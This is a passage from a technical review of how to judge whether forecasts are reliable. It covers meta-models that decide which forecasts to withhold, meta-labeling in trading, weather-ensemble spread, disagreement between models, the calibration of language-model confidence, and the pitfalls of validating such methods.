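Part of the gap between the two columns may be unavoidable, whatever meta-model is used. If the flagged days really are coin tosses given everything known at the time, no meta-model could find the right forecasts among them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* separates this randomness from other causes of the gap, which include a weak primary model, a bad ranking and a small test set. The oracle is a limit to measure against, and even a better method may not reach it.

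The curve depends only on how the meta-model ranks the forecasts, so a recalibration that keeps their order does not change the curve. In the same paper's tests on image classifiers, a common recalibration method made the stated probabilities more accurate but hardly reduced the gap to the oracle. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes the order, reduced the gap most.

Withholding also has diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes in discussing Chow's results. We first withhold the forecasts most likely to be wrong. In the running example, withholding a flagged forecast avoids 0.5 errors on average. After we have withheld all the flagged forecasts, withholding another avoids only 0.214 errors on average and gives up 0.786 correct forecasts.

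### A meta-model for deciding which forecasts to issue

Inácio and colleagues tested this kind of selection on monthly and quarterly series from forecasting competitions, drawn from two general collections, M1 and M3, and a tourism collection. The primary models were two neural networks, KAN and NHITS. For each series, the researchers moved forward through the second half, repeatedly training the network on all the data up to that point and forecasting the next six months or four quarters.

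They then turned each error into a rank among the errors on the same series. For series $i$ and time $t$, the target is

$$u_{i,t} = \frac{\text{number of other errors on series } i \text{ smaller than } e_{i,t}}{\text{number of forecasts on series } i + 1}$$

If a series has 19 forecasts and 15 of the errors are smaller than today's, today's target is 15/20 = 0.75. Ranking the errors removes differences of scale, which should make it easier to use the meta-model on new data. The meta-model, a collection of decision trees, predicts the target from statistics describing the latest 12 months or 8 quarters of the series. The forecast isn't an input, so the user can decide to withhold it before running the primary model.

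On later data from the collection the meta-model learned from, its predicted ranks had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual ranks, where 1 would be perfect. Inácio and colleagues then moved the meta-model from M3 to M1, and from M1 to tourism. Its rankings got worse, and in a few cases a simple measure of how much recent errors had varied did better. Adapting the meta-model on 30% of the forecasts from the new collection improved the rankings in every case. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that their gap to the oracle widened as test images became less like the training images.

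The results below are for monthly tourism with the KAN network, after adaptation. The error measure is a percentage error, so 0.288 means roughly 29%.

| Share of forecasts to withhold | Meta-model | Variability of recent errors | Interval width | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| 20% | 0.249 | 0.255 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
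| 40% | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.172 |

Using the meta-model to withhold 40% of forecasts lowered the mean error on the rest from 0.288 to 0.215, which is 63% of the reduction that the oracle achieved. The simple measure of recent variability achieved 52% without any training, and the two were nearly tied at a withholding rate of 10%, so the meta-model's advantage on this data set was small. It did better on quarterly tourism data, where withholding 40% lowered the KAN network's error from 0.272 to 0.180, compared with 0.236 for the simple measure. On the quarterly M1 series with the NHITS network, the simple measure was better at withholding rates of 5% and 10%.

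In the interval-width column, withholding the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error to 0.325, which was worse than withholding forecasts at random. One likely reason is the units. If the widths are in numbers of visitors, a popular destination will have wide intervals even when its percentage errors are small. The measure of recent variability uses percentage errors, so it doesn't have this problem. The result is therefore a reason to be careful when comparing interval widths across series, but only weak evidence against using interval width in general.

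Ranking each error within its own series also has a drawback. It trains the meta-model to find the moments when a series is unusually hard to forecast, which aren't always the moments with the largest errors overall. Suppose errors on one series range from 1% to 5% and errors on another from 20% to 60%. A perfect meta-model would give a high score to a 5% error on the easy series and a middling score to a 40% error on the hard one. A user who withheld the forecasts with the highest scores would withhold the more accurate of the two.

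Chow's rule needs an expected loss, so one cannot use the predicted rank in it. Inácio and colleagues also offer no guarantees. A user can choose to withhold about 40% of forecasts, but needs past outcomes from the new collection to find out what risk remains.

### Withholding part of a forecast

Many forecasts cover several steps at once, such as each of the next 24 hours. Withholding the whole forecast because of a few bad hours discards the good ones too, while deciding hour by hour can leave many gaps. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) compares three options: issue the whole forecast or none of it, issue the steps up to some point, or issue any unbroken stretch of steps.

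The rule subtracts a fixed credit from the expected error of each step issued and chooses the stretch with the lowest total. Suppose that after a crash, the expected errors for the next four hours are 8, 5, 2 and 1, and the credit is 3. The net amounts are 5, 2, −1 and −2. Every stretch that starts with the first hour has a positive total, so a method that must begin there should issue nothing. A method that can begin anywhere should issue the last two hours, which total −3. The user's target coverage determines the credit, since a larger credit makes longer stretches worthwhile.

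Stradiotti and colleagues gave the forecasting network a second output to estimate the expected errors and trained both outputs together. They tested this network on 24 data sets with target coverages from 70% to 95%. In the all-or-nothing setting, it had a lower risk than three established methods on 22 of the data sets. Its risk averaged 14% lower than with two methods based on interval width and 19% lower than with one that randomly switches off parts of the network to see how much the forecast changes. Cutting forecasts short lowered the risk by a further 7%, and allowing any unbroken stretch of the forecast lowered it by another 2%. The last gain is small because forecasts usually get worse further into the future, so the best stretch normally starts at the first step.

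The methods in these comparisons used different loss functions to train their networks, so some of the advantage may come from better forecasts rather than better choices about which to withhold. Stradiotti and colleagues also note that their method handles ambiguous cases but not new kinds of cases. A network may give a confident estimate for conditions absent from its training data, and the rule would then not withhold the forecast.

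### Meta-labeling in finance

For traders, withholding a forecast means not betting on it. Meta-labeling, which Marcos López de Prado introduced in his 2018 textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, leaves that decision to a meta-model, which estimates the probability that the forecast is right. That probability can also set the size of the bet. Size matters because a trader who wins nine bets of $1 and loses one of $10 has been right 90% of the time and has still lost a dollar. Sizing requires more accurate probabilities than a yes-or-no decision does, since the difference between 75% and 95% affects how much money is at stake.

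The method starts with a primary model that flags most of the good opportunities, along with many bad ones. The meta-model then removes as many of the bad ones as it can. The usual measures are precision, the share of flagged opportunities that are good, and recall, the share of all good opportunities that are flagged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and is high only when both are high.

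Suppose buying would pay on 400 out of 1,000 days:

| | Buy signals | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 600 | 360 | 240 | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |
| With a moderate filter | 400 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| With a strict filter | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 22.5% | 0.36 |

Recall can't go up, because the meta-model only removes signals. López de Prado claims in his book that meta-labeling will increase the F1 score, but this depends on the filter, since the moderate one raises it slightly and the strict one halves it. If a right trade earns one unit and a wrong one loses one, the totals for the three rows are 120, 200 and 80. If a wrong trade loses three units, the totals are −360, 0 and 60, and the strict filter is best despite its low F1 score. As with Chow's rule, how much to withhold depends on how much an error loses.

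*Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* describes a very strict filter. The paper's primary model is Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model, adapted to share prices and tested on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A second neural network judged whether each forecast of a rise or fall was reliable. For forecasts of a rise, filtering raised precision from 55% to 70% but cut recall from 52% to 7%. For forecasts of a fall, it raised precision from 32% to 83% but cut recall from 46% to 4% and the F1 score from 38% to 8%. The system acted on only 2% of the forecasts of a fall.

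The 83% is less impressive than it looks. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* doesn't give the number of test days, but if there were 300, 2% of them would be six trades, and five right out of six is 83%. The workshop paper also reports no profits or trading costs. A simpler filter, such as acting only when Chronos predicts a large move, might have done as well.

The evidence from firms that promote the method is weaker still. Hudson & Thames' *Meta Labeling (A Toy Example)* demonstrates it on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s. The primary model was deliberately set to answer "3" too readily, and adding a meta-model improved the scores. But raising the primary model's own threshold would also have removed many of the false 3s, and the demonstration doesn't include that comparison.

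Other trading research skips the second model and lets a single classifier abstain. In *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021), some classifiers could predict "buy", "sell" or "flat" (no large move), or decline to predict. A trader does nothing in response to either "flat" or an abstention, although only "flat" is a forecast. One of the classifiers, a random forest, made its "flat" predictions with high confidence. Flat periods made up 54% of all its test cases but only 36% of those where it abstained. A classifier can therefore have a low abstention rate because it confidently predicts "flat" so often, which is of limited use to a trader looking for profits.

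Some practitioners object that a second model can't improve a machine-learning model if both use the same data. This objection is weaker when the two models are trained for different objectives. If a share rises by 2%, forecasts of +6% and −2% have the same squared error, but only trading on the first makes money. A primary model trained on squared error doesn't distinguish between these forecasts, but a meta-model trained on whether the direction was right can learn to. Some traders prefer to train the primary model on direction from the start.

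Another doubt is whether meta-labeling makes prediction any easier. If a primary model issues a "buy" signal every day, deciding which signals to follow is the same problem as predicting the market. The method is more likely to work when the primary signals contain useful information that the meta-model couldn't easily learn on its own, for example when they come from an experienced trader or an economic theory. López de Prado recommends it for signals based on economic theory.

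## Spread and disagreement as signs of reliability

Some systems make many forecasts of the same event, and the differences between them are a sign of how hard the event is to predict. A forecaster can use these differences to estimate how far to trust a forecast without a trained meta-model or a record of past errors, but needs that record to check whether the estimate is reliable.

Weather services have the longest experience with this. In *Forecasting forecast skill*, a paper for a workshop at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh (1986) gave the field its slogan: "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!" Early attempts to follow it resembled meta-models. In *On the Prediction of Forecast Skill*, Palmer and Tibaldi (1988) used four sets of predictors in a regression on six winters of data to predict how good a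 weather forecast would be.

Ensembles later became the usual method. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 members, each a simulation that starts from a slightly different estimate of the present weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these small differences grow, and they grow faster on days when the weather is harder to predict. The spread, usually the standard deviation of the members, is therefore larger on those days.

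### Why even a perfect ensemble looks mediocre

The obvious way to test an ensemble is to correlate its spread with the size of its errors, but the correlations tend to be disappointingly low. *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* (Grimit and Mass) lists many studies in which the correlation generally stayed below 0.6–0.7. *Skill prediction of local weather forecasts based on the ECMWF ensemble* (Ziehmann, 2001) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for five-day temperature forecasts at Dresden. But *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998) points out that the correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, one that samples every source of error correctly.

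An ensemble's spread describes the range of likely errors, and the actual error is a single draw from that range. Suppose a perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 degree on calm days and 2 degrees on unsettled days, with normally distributed errors. If we pick one day of each kind at random, the calm day will have the larger error about 30% of the time.

We can work out how high the correlation can go. Let the error be $e = sz$, where $s$ is the spread and $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $s$. The average of $|z|$ is $c = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Then

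$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,|e|) = c\,\mathrm{Var}(s), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(|e|) = E[s^2] - c^2\,(E[s])^2$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho = \frac{c\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)}}{\sqrt{E[s^2] - c^2\,(E[s])^2}}$$

The result depends on how much the spread varies from day to day. Following a 1993 model by the meteorologist Peter Houtekamer, assume that $\ln s$ is normal with standard deviation $b$. A $b$ of 0.2 means that the spread typically varies by about 20%. Under this assumption $E[s^2] = (E[s])^2 e^{b^2}$, and the formula becomes

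$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(1-e^{-b^2}\right)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-b^2}}}$$

| Variation in spread, $b$ | Correlation for a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.80 |

Grimit and Mass put the typical $b$ for real ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5, so a perfect ensemble would usually have a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53. Dresden's 0.3 is therefore not far below what was possible. The formula also implies that two equally good ensembles can have very different correlations if one covers a region where the spread hardly varies. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* maps $b$ for three-day winter forecasts, using a simplified model of the atmosphere. The spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, so it should be most useful there.

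Spread that correlates only weakly with error can still be useful, but less so on an ordinary day. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with $b = 0.5$. They predicted the size of the error from the ensemble's own distribution and, for comparison, from the record of all past errors. Using the ensemble's distribution improved the score by only 6%. Most of the gain came on days when the spread was unusually large or small, which is also when Whitaker and Loughe expect it to be most useful.

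### Checking the spread against many outcomes

Suppose the spread is 2 degrees and the forecast misses by 5. Even with a perfect ensemble, a miss at least that large happens on about one in 80 such days. A single outcome therefore can't show that the spread was wrong, because the spread estimates the typical error over many such days. A fair check is to collect all the days with a spread of about 2 degrees, see whether their root-mean-square error is also about 2 degrees, and repeat this for other spreads. This takes a lot of data, since even with 50 independent days in a group, the estimate of the typical error has a standard error of about 10%.

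Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, compared spread with error in ECMWF forecasts for North America in 2004. For four-day forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa, which describes the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, the correlation was 0.43. The relationship was much clearer when Roulston sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000. The averages then rose with the spread in a nearly straight line. This evidence is weaker than the size of the blocks suggests, because forecasts for neighbouring places on the same day share much of their error.

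Grouping cases by spread can make a reliable ensemble look unreliable when it has few members. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 cases in which the ensemble was perfect by construction. With few members, the error still rose too slowly as the spread increased. A small ensemble measures spread imprecisely, so the group with the largest measured spread contains many cases where chance inflated the measurement. Errors in that group are smaller than the measured spread implies, and errors in the group with the smallest spread are larger.

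In one of these simulations, a line fitted to squared error against ensemble variance should have a slope of 1, but the slope is about 0.24 with 11 members, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250. Someone unaware of this effect of ensemble size could easily conclude that a perfect 11-member ensemble was nearly useless. Spaeth and Roberts show how to calculate the expected flattening from the forecasts alone, so that one can compare the actual slope with the slope expected from a perfect ensemble of the same size.

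### What weather ensembles achieve

Roulston also compared the spread with two signs that take much less computation. One was the average error at the same place over the latest 30 forecasts that could already be checked. The other was the local gradient, which is how sharply the forecast changes from one place to the next. It matters because a weather front in slightly the wrong position causes large errors where the gradient is steep. The table gives the share of the variance in error size that each sign explained for four-day forecasts.

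| | Spread | Recent errors | Local gradient | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential, across places and days | 18.4% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 19.1% |
| Geopotential, over time at one place | 15.9% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Temperature, across places and days | 14.7% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Temperature, over time at one place | 10.8% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

For temperature, recent errors did almost as well as the spread of a 50-member ensemble when compared across places and days. But much of this was because some places are always harder to forecast than others, which doesn't help someone decide whether to trust today's forecast for their own town. At a single place, the spread was clearly the best sign of reliability. The linear combination of all three signs, itself a small meta-model, did better still. So it seems best to use the spread as one input to a meta-model, at least where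 past outcomes are available to train one.

For a different measure of agreement, Ziehmann divided each month's temperatures at Dresden into ten equally likely intervals and counted the ensemble members in each. The forecast was the interval with the most members. Five-day forecasts were right 28% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among the tenth of forecasts with the strongest agreement, where more than 35 of the 50 members fell in one interval, about 45% were right. Two years of data include only about 70 such forecasts, so the 45% figure could be off by several percentage points.

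Strong disagreement was a less useful sign. Ziehmann notes that a small spread keeps the forecast close to the outcome, but a forecast with a large spread can still be close. In a further test, a randomly chosen member replaced the real weather, which made the ensemble perfect by construction. The hardest cases then stood out more clearly, so part of the weakness at Dresden came from flaws in the ensemble.

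Newer ensembles use machine learning, and researchers usually check their spread with a ratio. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learned ensemble, defines it for $M$ members as

$$\text{spread/skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \times \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean}}$$

The square root allows for the extra error that comes from averaging a limited number of members. A perfect ensemble has a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio usually means that the spread is too small. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, report the ratio for three machine-learned ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based one, measured at individual grid points and averaged over seven weather variables:

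| Ensemble | Ratio at 5 days | Ratio at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS-ENS (ECMWF, machine-learned) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Atlas (NVIDIA, machine-learned) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FourCastNet 3 (machine-learned) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| IFS-ENS (ECMWF, physics-based) | 0.87 | 0.88 |

All four ensembles have 10% to 18% too little spread, and the machine-learned ones are not consistently better or worse than the physics-based one. Differences can be larger for individual variables and systems. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that for geopotential at 500 hPa, the spread of ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did. *HRRRCast* (2025) reports an average spread-to-error ratio of 0.6 for a machine-learned regional system, so its errors were about 1.7 times as large as its spread.

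A ratio of 1 is a kind of calibration and has the same limitation. An ensemble with the same spread every day could have that ratio without showing which days were hard to forecast.

The ratio also depends on what is being forecast. Adamov and colleagues turned single-forecast models into ensembles by making small random changes to their learned parameters. After ten days, the ensemble made from the GraphCast model had a ratio of 1.08 at individual grid points, close to ideal. For the average over the whole map the ratio was 3.2, so the spread was about three times too large. Each member uses one altered set of parameters, which pushes its entire map in the same direction. A user who had checked only individual points would have greatly overestimated the uncertainty of the average.

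*TyphoonWorld* (2026) directly tests whether the spread of a machine-learned ensemble correlates with its error, using forecasts of satellite images of typhoons. For individual pixels, the correlation was 0.25, and a network trained to output its own variance reached 0.33. For whole image sequences, the correlation was 0.78. The 0.80 limit for single errors does not apply to this last figure, because averaging over many pixels removes much of the random variation.

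Even the correlation of 0.78 is less impressive than it looks, because the average gradient of the latest image alone had a correlation of 0.75 with the error. The ensemble did add some information, since a correlation of 0.41 remained after the researchers removed the effect of seven such image statistics. But a user who only wants to know which typhoon sequences are hard to forecast could learn most of that without an ensemble.

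A small spread doesn't always mean that a forecast is informative. Kleeman (2008), in *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere*, measured how far forecasts from a simplified global model differed from the normal range of weather. The difference varied more with the ensemble mean's distance from normal than with the spread. When the spread is average, a forecast of extreme heat adds much more to the base rate than a forecast of ordinary weather.

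Some methods use the ensemble to estimate its own skill. *Perfect model estimates of seasonal forecast skill* (Specq, Ardilouze and Batté, 2026) compares the mean of a seasonal ensemble with each of its members, as if that member were the real outcome, and averages the results. This gives a skill estimate for a single forecast before the season ends, but it assumes that the real climate behaves like one of the members. If the model is wrong in a way that affects every member, the estimate will be too optimistic.

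### Disagreement between different models

One way to look for errors in a forecasting model is to compare it with models built on different principles. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014, summarised in a VoxEU column) compares six common methods of forecasting financial risk, from simple moving averages to GARCH models and extreme value theory. They applied all six to the same asset on the same day and divided the highest risk forecast by the lowest. If all six were accurate, the ratio would be close to 1. During financial crises, it often exceeded 10 under the Basel II rules for bank capital.

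A bank could then have two approved models, one of which puts the risk of a portfolio at $1 and the other at $10. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of the models is off by a factor of at least $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so the bank can tell that something is wrong before it sees the outcome. The ratio doesn't show which model is off by that much. It also depends on the choice of models, since adding a seventh can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and one poor model is enough to make it large. Danielsson and colleagues therefore apply it to models that have already passed the usual tests.

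Agreement doesn't put any such limit on the error. Write the errors of two models as $e_1 = k + u_1$ and $e_2 = k + u_2$, where $k$ is the error they share and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their separate errors. The difference between the forecasts is

$$e_1 - e_2 = u_1 - u_2$$

The shared error cancels out, so the models can agree perfectly and both be far off.

Suppose two temperature models each have a typical error of 3 degrees. If their errors are independent, the forecasts typically differ by about 4.2 degrees, and their average has a typical error of 2.1 degrees. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts typically differ by only 1.3 degrees, but their average has a typical error of 2.9 degrees. Someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would put more trust in the correlated pair, even though its average is less accurate.

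Disagreement can still be useful when models share errors, provided that the shared and separate errors tend to grow in the same conditions. This is presumably why ensemble spread works, since every member uses much the same model. Spread fails as a signal when conditions increase only the shared error. Danielsson and colleagues give a reason to expect this in finance. Crises are so rare in the data that risk models have to rely on strong assumptions, which are most likely to fail when a calm market turns into a crisis. If the models share such an assumption, they may all underestimate the risk beforehand and start to disagree only once the crisis has begun. Danielsson and colleagues accept that forecasts could systematically overstate or understate market risk without anyone being able to detect it.

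AI weather models can agree because they share the same errors. According to Adamov and colleagues, most of them learn from the same data set, ERA5, a reconstruction of more than 40 years of past weather. Many also learn to minimise squared error, which pulls a single-value forecast towards the average outcome. On a day of record heat, five such models could agree closely and all forecast temperatures that are too low. Comparing them with a physics-based model would be a better check, though not a fully independent one, because ERA5 comes partly from a physics-based model.

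### Language models and their own confidence

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes two ways to measure how confident a language model is when it forecasts an event such as an election or a sports match. One is to have the model rate the likelihood on a scale from 1 to 10. The other is to average the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote its answer. The second method requires access to those probabilities, and it partly measures how predictable the wording was, which may have little to do with the event.

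Stated confidence seems to separate better forecasts from worse ones. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven language models forecast football matches as a home win, a draw or an away win, and ranked the forecasts by stated confidence within each model and set-up. The share of correct forecasts rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident, and the Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423. But some matches have an obvious favourite, and a model's win probabilities already reflect that, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence adds anything to those probabilities.

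The same study found no consistent bias in the win probabilities themselves. But it tested the average of the seven models' probabilities, and averaging tends to make extreme probabilities more moderate, so individual models may well be overconfident even when their average isn't.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that one forecasting model, EF-8B, was overconfident. When the model stated a probability of 0.93 that its answer was correct, it was right 70% of the time. At 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time. Chow's rule withholds forecasts whose probability of being correct falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, a user who trusted the model's 0.75 would issue those forecasts even though they are wrong more often than not.

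The researchers also trained a probe, a small white-box meta-model that uses the network's internal signals to estimate whether the answer is correct. The probe's average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

Overconfidence also appears outside forecasting. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gave language models ten-option exam questions that they answered correctly only 16% to 29% of the time, and every main model was overconfident. In the worst cases, the model's stated confidence was high even though its token probabilities showed uncertainty.

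If the overconfidence is regular, it is fairly easy to correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which also doesn't concern forecasting, found an average gap of between 0.16 and 0.27 between stated confidence and accuracy. Using questions with known answers to map each level of stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level reduced the gap to between 0.005 and 0.032. For EF-8B, this would mean reading 0.93 as about 0.70.

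This correction keeps the order of the forecasts, so it can't help when the order is poor. On a set of Al Jazeera questions, EF-8B's stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.587 for separating right answers from wrong ones, not much better than guessing. A user who had checked the model only on other questions would have had no warning of this.

One can also ask a language model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary, much as weather forecasters compare the runs of an ensemble. None of the results above test whether this variation predicts forecasting errors, and consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain every time shows no variation, yet by that estimate a forecast of rain would be wrong on 30% of such days. The repeated answers also come from one model with one set of training data, so the same false belief can appear in all of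 them.

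## Why a meta-model is hard to validate

Testing a meta-model takes more outcomes than testing the forecasts it judges. A primary model's accuracy is one average over all its forecasts. A meta-model's value depends on the difference between the primary model's average accuracy on accepted forecasts and on flagged ones, and each of those averages covers only some of the forecasts.

### Too few outcomes

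The meta-model in the running example looked useful because 78.6% of the accepted forecasts were right, compared with 50% of the flagged ones. Suppose the record held only 40 forecasts, in nearly the same proportions. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}+\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_f$ are the shares of accepted and flagged forecasts that were right, and $n_a$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of each.

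| | 40 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted forecasts that were right | 22 of 28 | 550 of 700 |
| Flagged forecasts that were right | 6 of 12 | 150 of 300 |
| Gap | 28.6 points | 28.6 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 16.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap plus or minus two standard errors | −4 to 61 points | 22 to 35 points |

With 40 forecasts, the range for the gap includes zero. Someone who flagged 12 of the 40 at random would get a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The primary model's overall accuracy is easier to estimate, with a standard error of only 7 points. Measuring the gap that precisely would take about five times as many outcomes.

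To have an 80% chance that the measured gap exceeds two standard errors, one needs about 100 forecasts if the true gap is 28.6 points and about 850 if it is 10 points. A service can collect 100 outcomes in just over three months if it makes one forecast a day, but would need 100 years if it makes one a year.

Seasonal climate forecasting is close to that second case. *Probabilistic skill in ensemble seasonal forecasts* (Smith, Du and colleagues, 2014) tested five climate models on sea temperatures in the part of the tropical Pacific used to track El Niño. To get as many outcomes as possible, the modelling centres had run the models as if forecasting from each year between 1960 and 2005. For any one starting month, that still gives only 46 forecasts with outcomes. A meta-model that flagged 30% of them would flag about 14.

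The score was $-\log_2 p(Y)$, where $p(Y)$ is the probability density that the forecast put on the temperature $Y$ that occurred. A model that improves on the base rate by one unit puts twice as much density on the outcome as the base rate does. For forecasts starting in November, the models appeared to beat the base rate up to 14 months ahead. At the longer lead times, the improvement was about a quarter of a unit, or 19% more density.

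Part of this result depended on how the researchers reused the data. They fitted a few parameters to turn each small ensemble of simulations into a probability forecast. They fitted these parameters with one year left out at a time and then used the median values, which let each outcome slightly influence the forecast scored against it. When they held back more data, the significant improvement lasted four months instead of 14.

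It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. The stricter test also leaves less data for fitting, which makes the forecasts worse. Only new outcomes could settle the question, and Smith and colleagues point out that collecting enough of them would take a decade or more. They expected the models to be retired before the archive had grown much.

An obvious remedy is to pool more forecasts, for example from all four starting months, which would give 184. But an El Niño that is under way in August is usually still there in November, so these aren't 184 separate pieces of evidence. If every pair of $n$ observations has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

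$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With 100 observations and a correlation of just 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9, so the observations give about as precise an estimate of the average as 9 independent ones would. *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference* (Spanos, 2010) calculates that, under these conditions, a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 31.7% of the time.

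The same problem affects the El Niño meta-model of Groom and colleagues. Although it has many thousands of small models, all their forecasts start in the same 11 years, which contain only a few El Niño and La Niña episodes.

One remedy that needs no extra resources is to compare two meta-models forecast by forecast, instead of scoring each against the base rate and checking whether the ranges overlap. Smith and colleagues note that one model can beat another on every forecast while their ranges still overlap, because both do well in easy years and badly in hard ones. In their data, direct comparison showed that the European Centre's model was better than several others whose ranges overlapped its own.

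### Test cases that aren't really new

A test is also misleading if information from the test cases has leaked into the models. The simplest form of leakage is to train a meta-model on the primary model's errors on its own training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data. A subtler form can occur even when the primary model was not trained on the days used to train the meta-model. Suppose a team builds ten versions of the traffic model and keeps the one with the highest accuracy in 2024. Some of that accuracy is luck, so the model's errors in 2024 are smaller than its future errors will be, and a meta-model trained on them will underestimate future errors.

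Leakage can also come from overlap in time. Suppose a model forecasts the average temperature of the next 30 days and issues a new forecast every day. Two consecutive forecasts share 29 of their 30 days, so they are usually right or wrong together. If someone splits the forecasts randomly into equal training and test sets, nearly every test case has a close copy in the training set. A meta-model could then score well by memorizing which weeks went badly, which would not help it judge forecasts of future months.

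The remedy is to split by time, with all the training cases before all the test cases and a gap of at least 30 days between them. When cases resemble each other for reasons other than time, it helps to keep each group of similar cases on one side of the split. Li and Liu did this with 3,737 training runs of language models, which fell into 24 groups that shared a model width, a batch size and an amount of training data. They hid all the outcomes in one group, predicted them from the other 23 groups, and repeated this for each group. Within a group, the predicted and actual rankings of the runs had an average correlation of 0.967. A random split would have been an easier test, because runs from the same group would have been on both sides.

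Even a careful split only tests the kind of novelty it withholds. In another test, Li and Liu predicted the results of large training runs from records of smaller ones. The average error was 0.018 when the smaller runs included every recipe for mixing training data used in the large runs. It rose to 0.112, about six times as high, when they included none of those recipes.

A team may also be tempted to try many meta-models and report the best. In the example with 40 forecasts, one random set of flags has an 8% chance of producing a gap of 28.6 points or more. If a team tries 20 such useless meta-models on the same 40 forecasts, the chance that at least one produces a gap that large is about 80%. Even if each test is sound, the best score of the 20 is weaker evidence than the same score from a meta-model tested alone.

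A third split deals with this. The traffic team could train the primary model on 2021 and 2022, train several meta-models on its errors in 2023, choose among them on 2024, and test only the chosen one on 2025. The 2025 score is then a fair estimate, as long as nobody changes the meta-model after seeing it. But each split leaves fewer outcomes for each step. Dividing the 46 years of seasonal forecasts evenly among these four steps would leave 11 or 12 years for each.

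Smith and colleagues avoided one form of the problem by choosing their two ocean regions before looking at the scores anywhere else. Someone who searches the whole globe for regions where a model does well will find some by chance. But they still used the same outcomes to identify the European Centre's model as the best and to show its advantage. They acknowledge this in a footnote and add that picking the best model in advance is hard, perhaps impossible.

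### A forecast frozen in advance

The surest protection against leakage is to publish the forecast before the outcome exists. Li and Liu did this for the Marin Hero Run, the public training of a language model with about 535 billion parameters. Their model forecasts how another model's training will go rather than whether a forecast is right, but one could test a meta-model the same way.

They froze their forecast on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next measurement. By then the run had completed 3.84% of its training. The forecast used five measurements from the run and the records of four smaller runs to predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, for the rest of the training.

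By 24 September, 14 more measurements had come in, all inside the forecast's 90% range. The forecast's average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for the Marin project's own formula. The public log then listed the run as crashed, with 14.61% of the training done at the last measurement, so the forecast of the final loss remains untested.

Li and Liu froze the forecast, but they settled the scoring rules after the first two of the 14 measurements had arrived. Their proof of the date is a timestamp in their own version-control system, not an independent registry. Neither point seems serious here, because the other 12 measurements were still to come and the difference in error is too large to be explained easily by a convenient choice of rule.

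A bigger limitation is that 14 measurements along one smooth curve are closer to a single test than to 14. Li and Liu's model also used five early measurements from the run, which the Marin formula didn't. Without them, the model's average error was 0.0788, worse than the formula's. The result is good evidence that early measurements help to forecast the next stretch of a run, but it is little evidence of whether the model is better than the formula when both have the same information.

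### Conditions that neither model has seen

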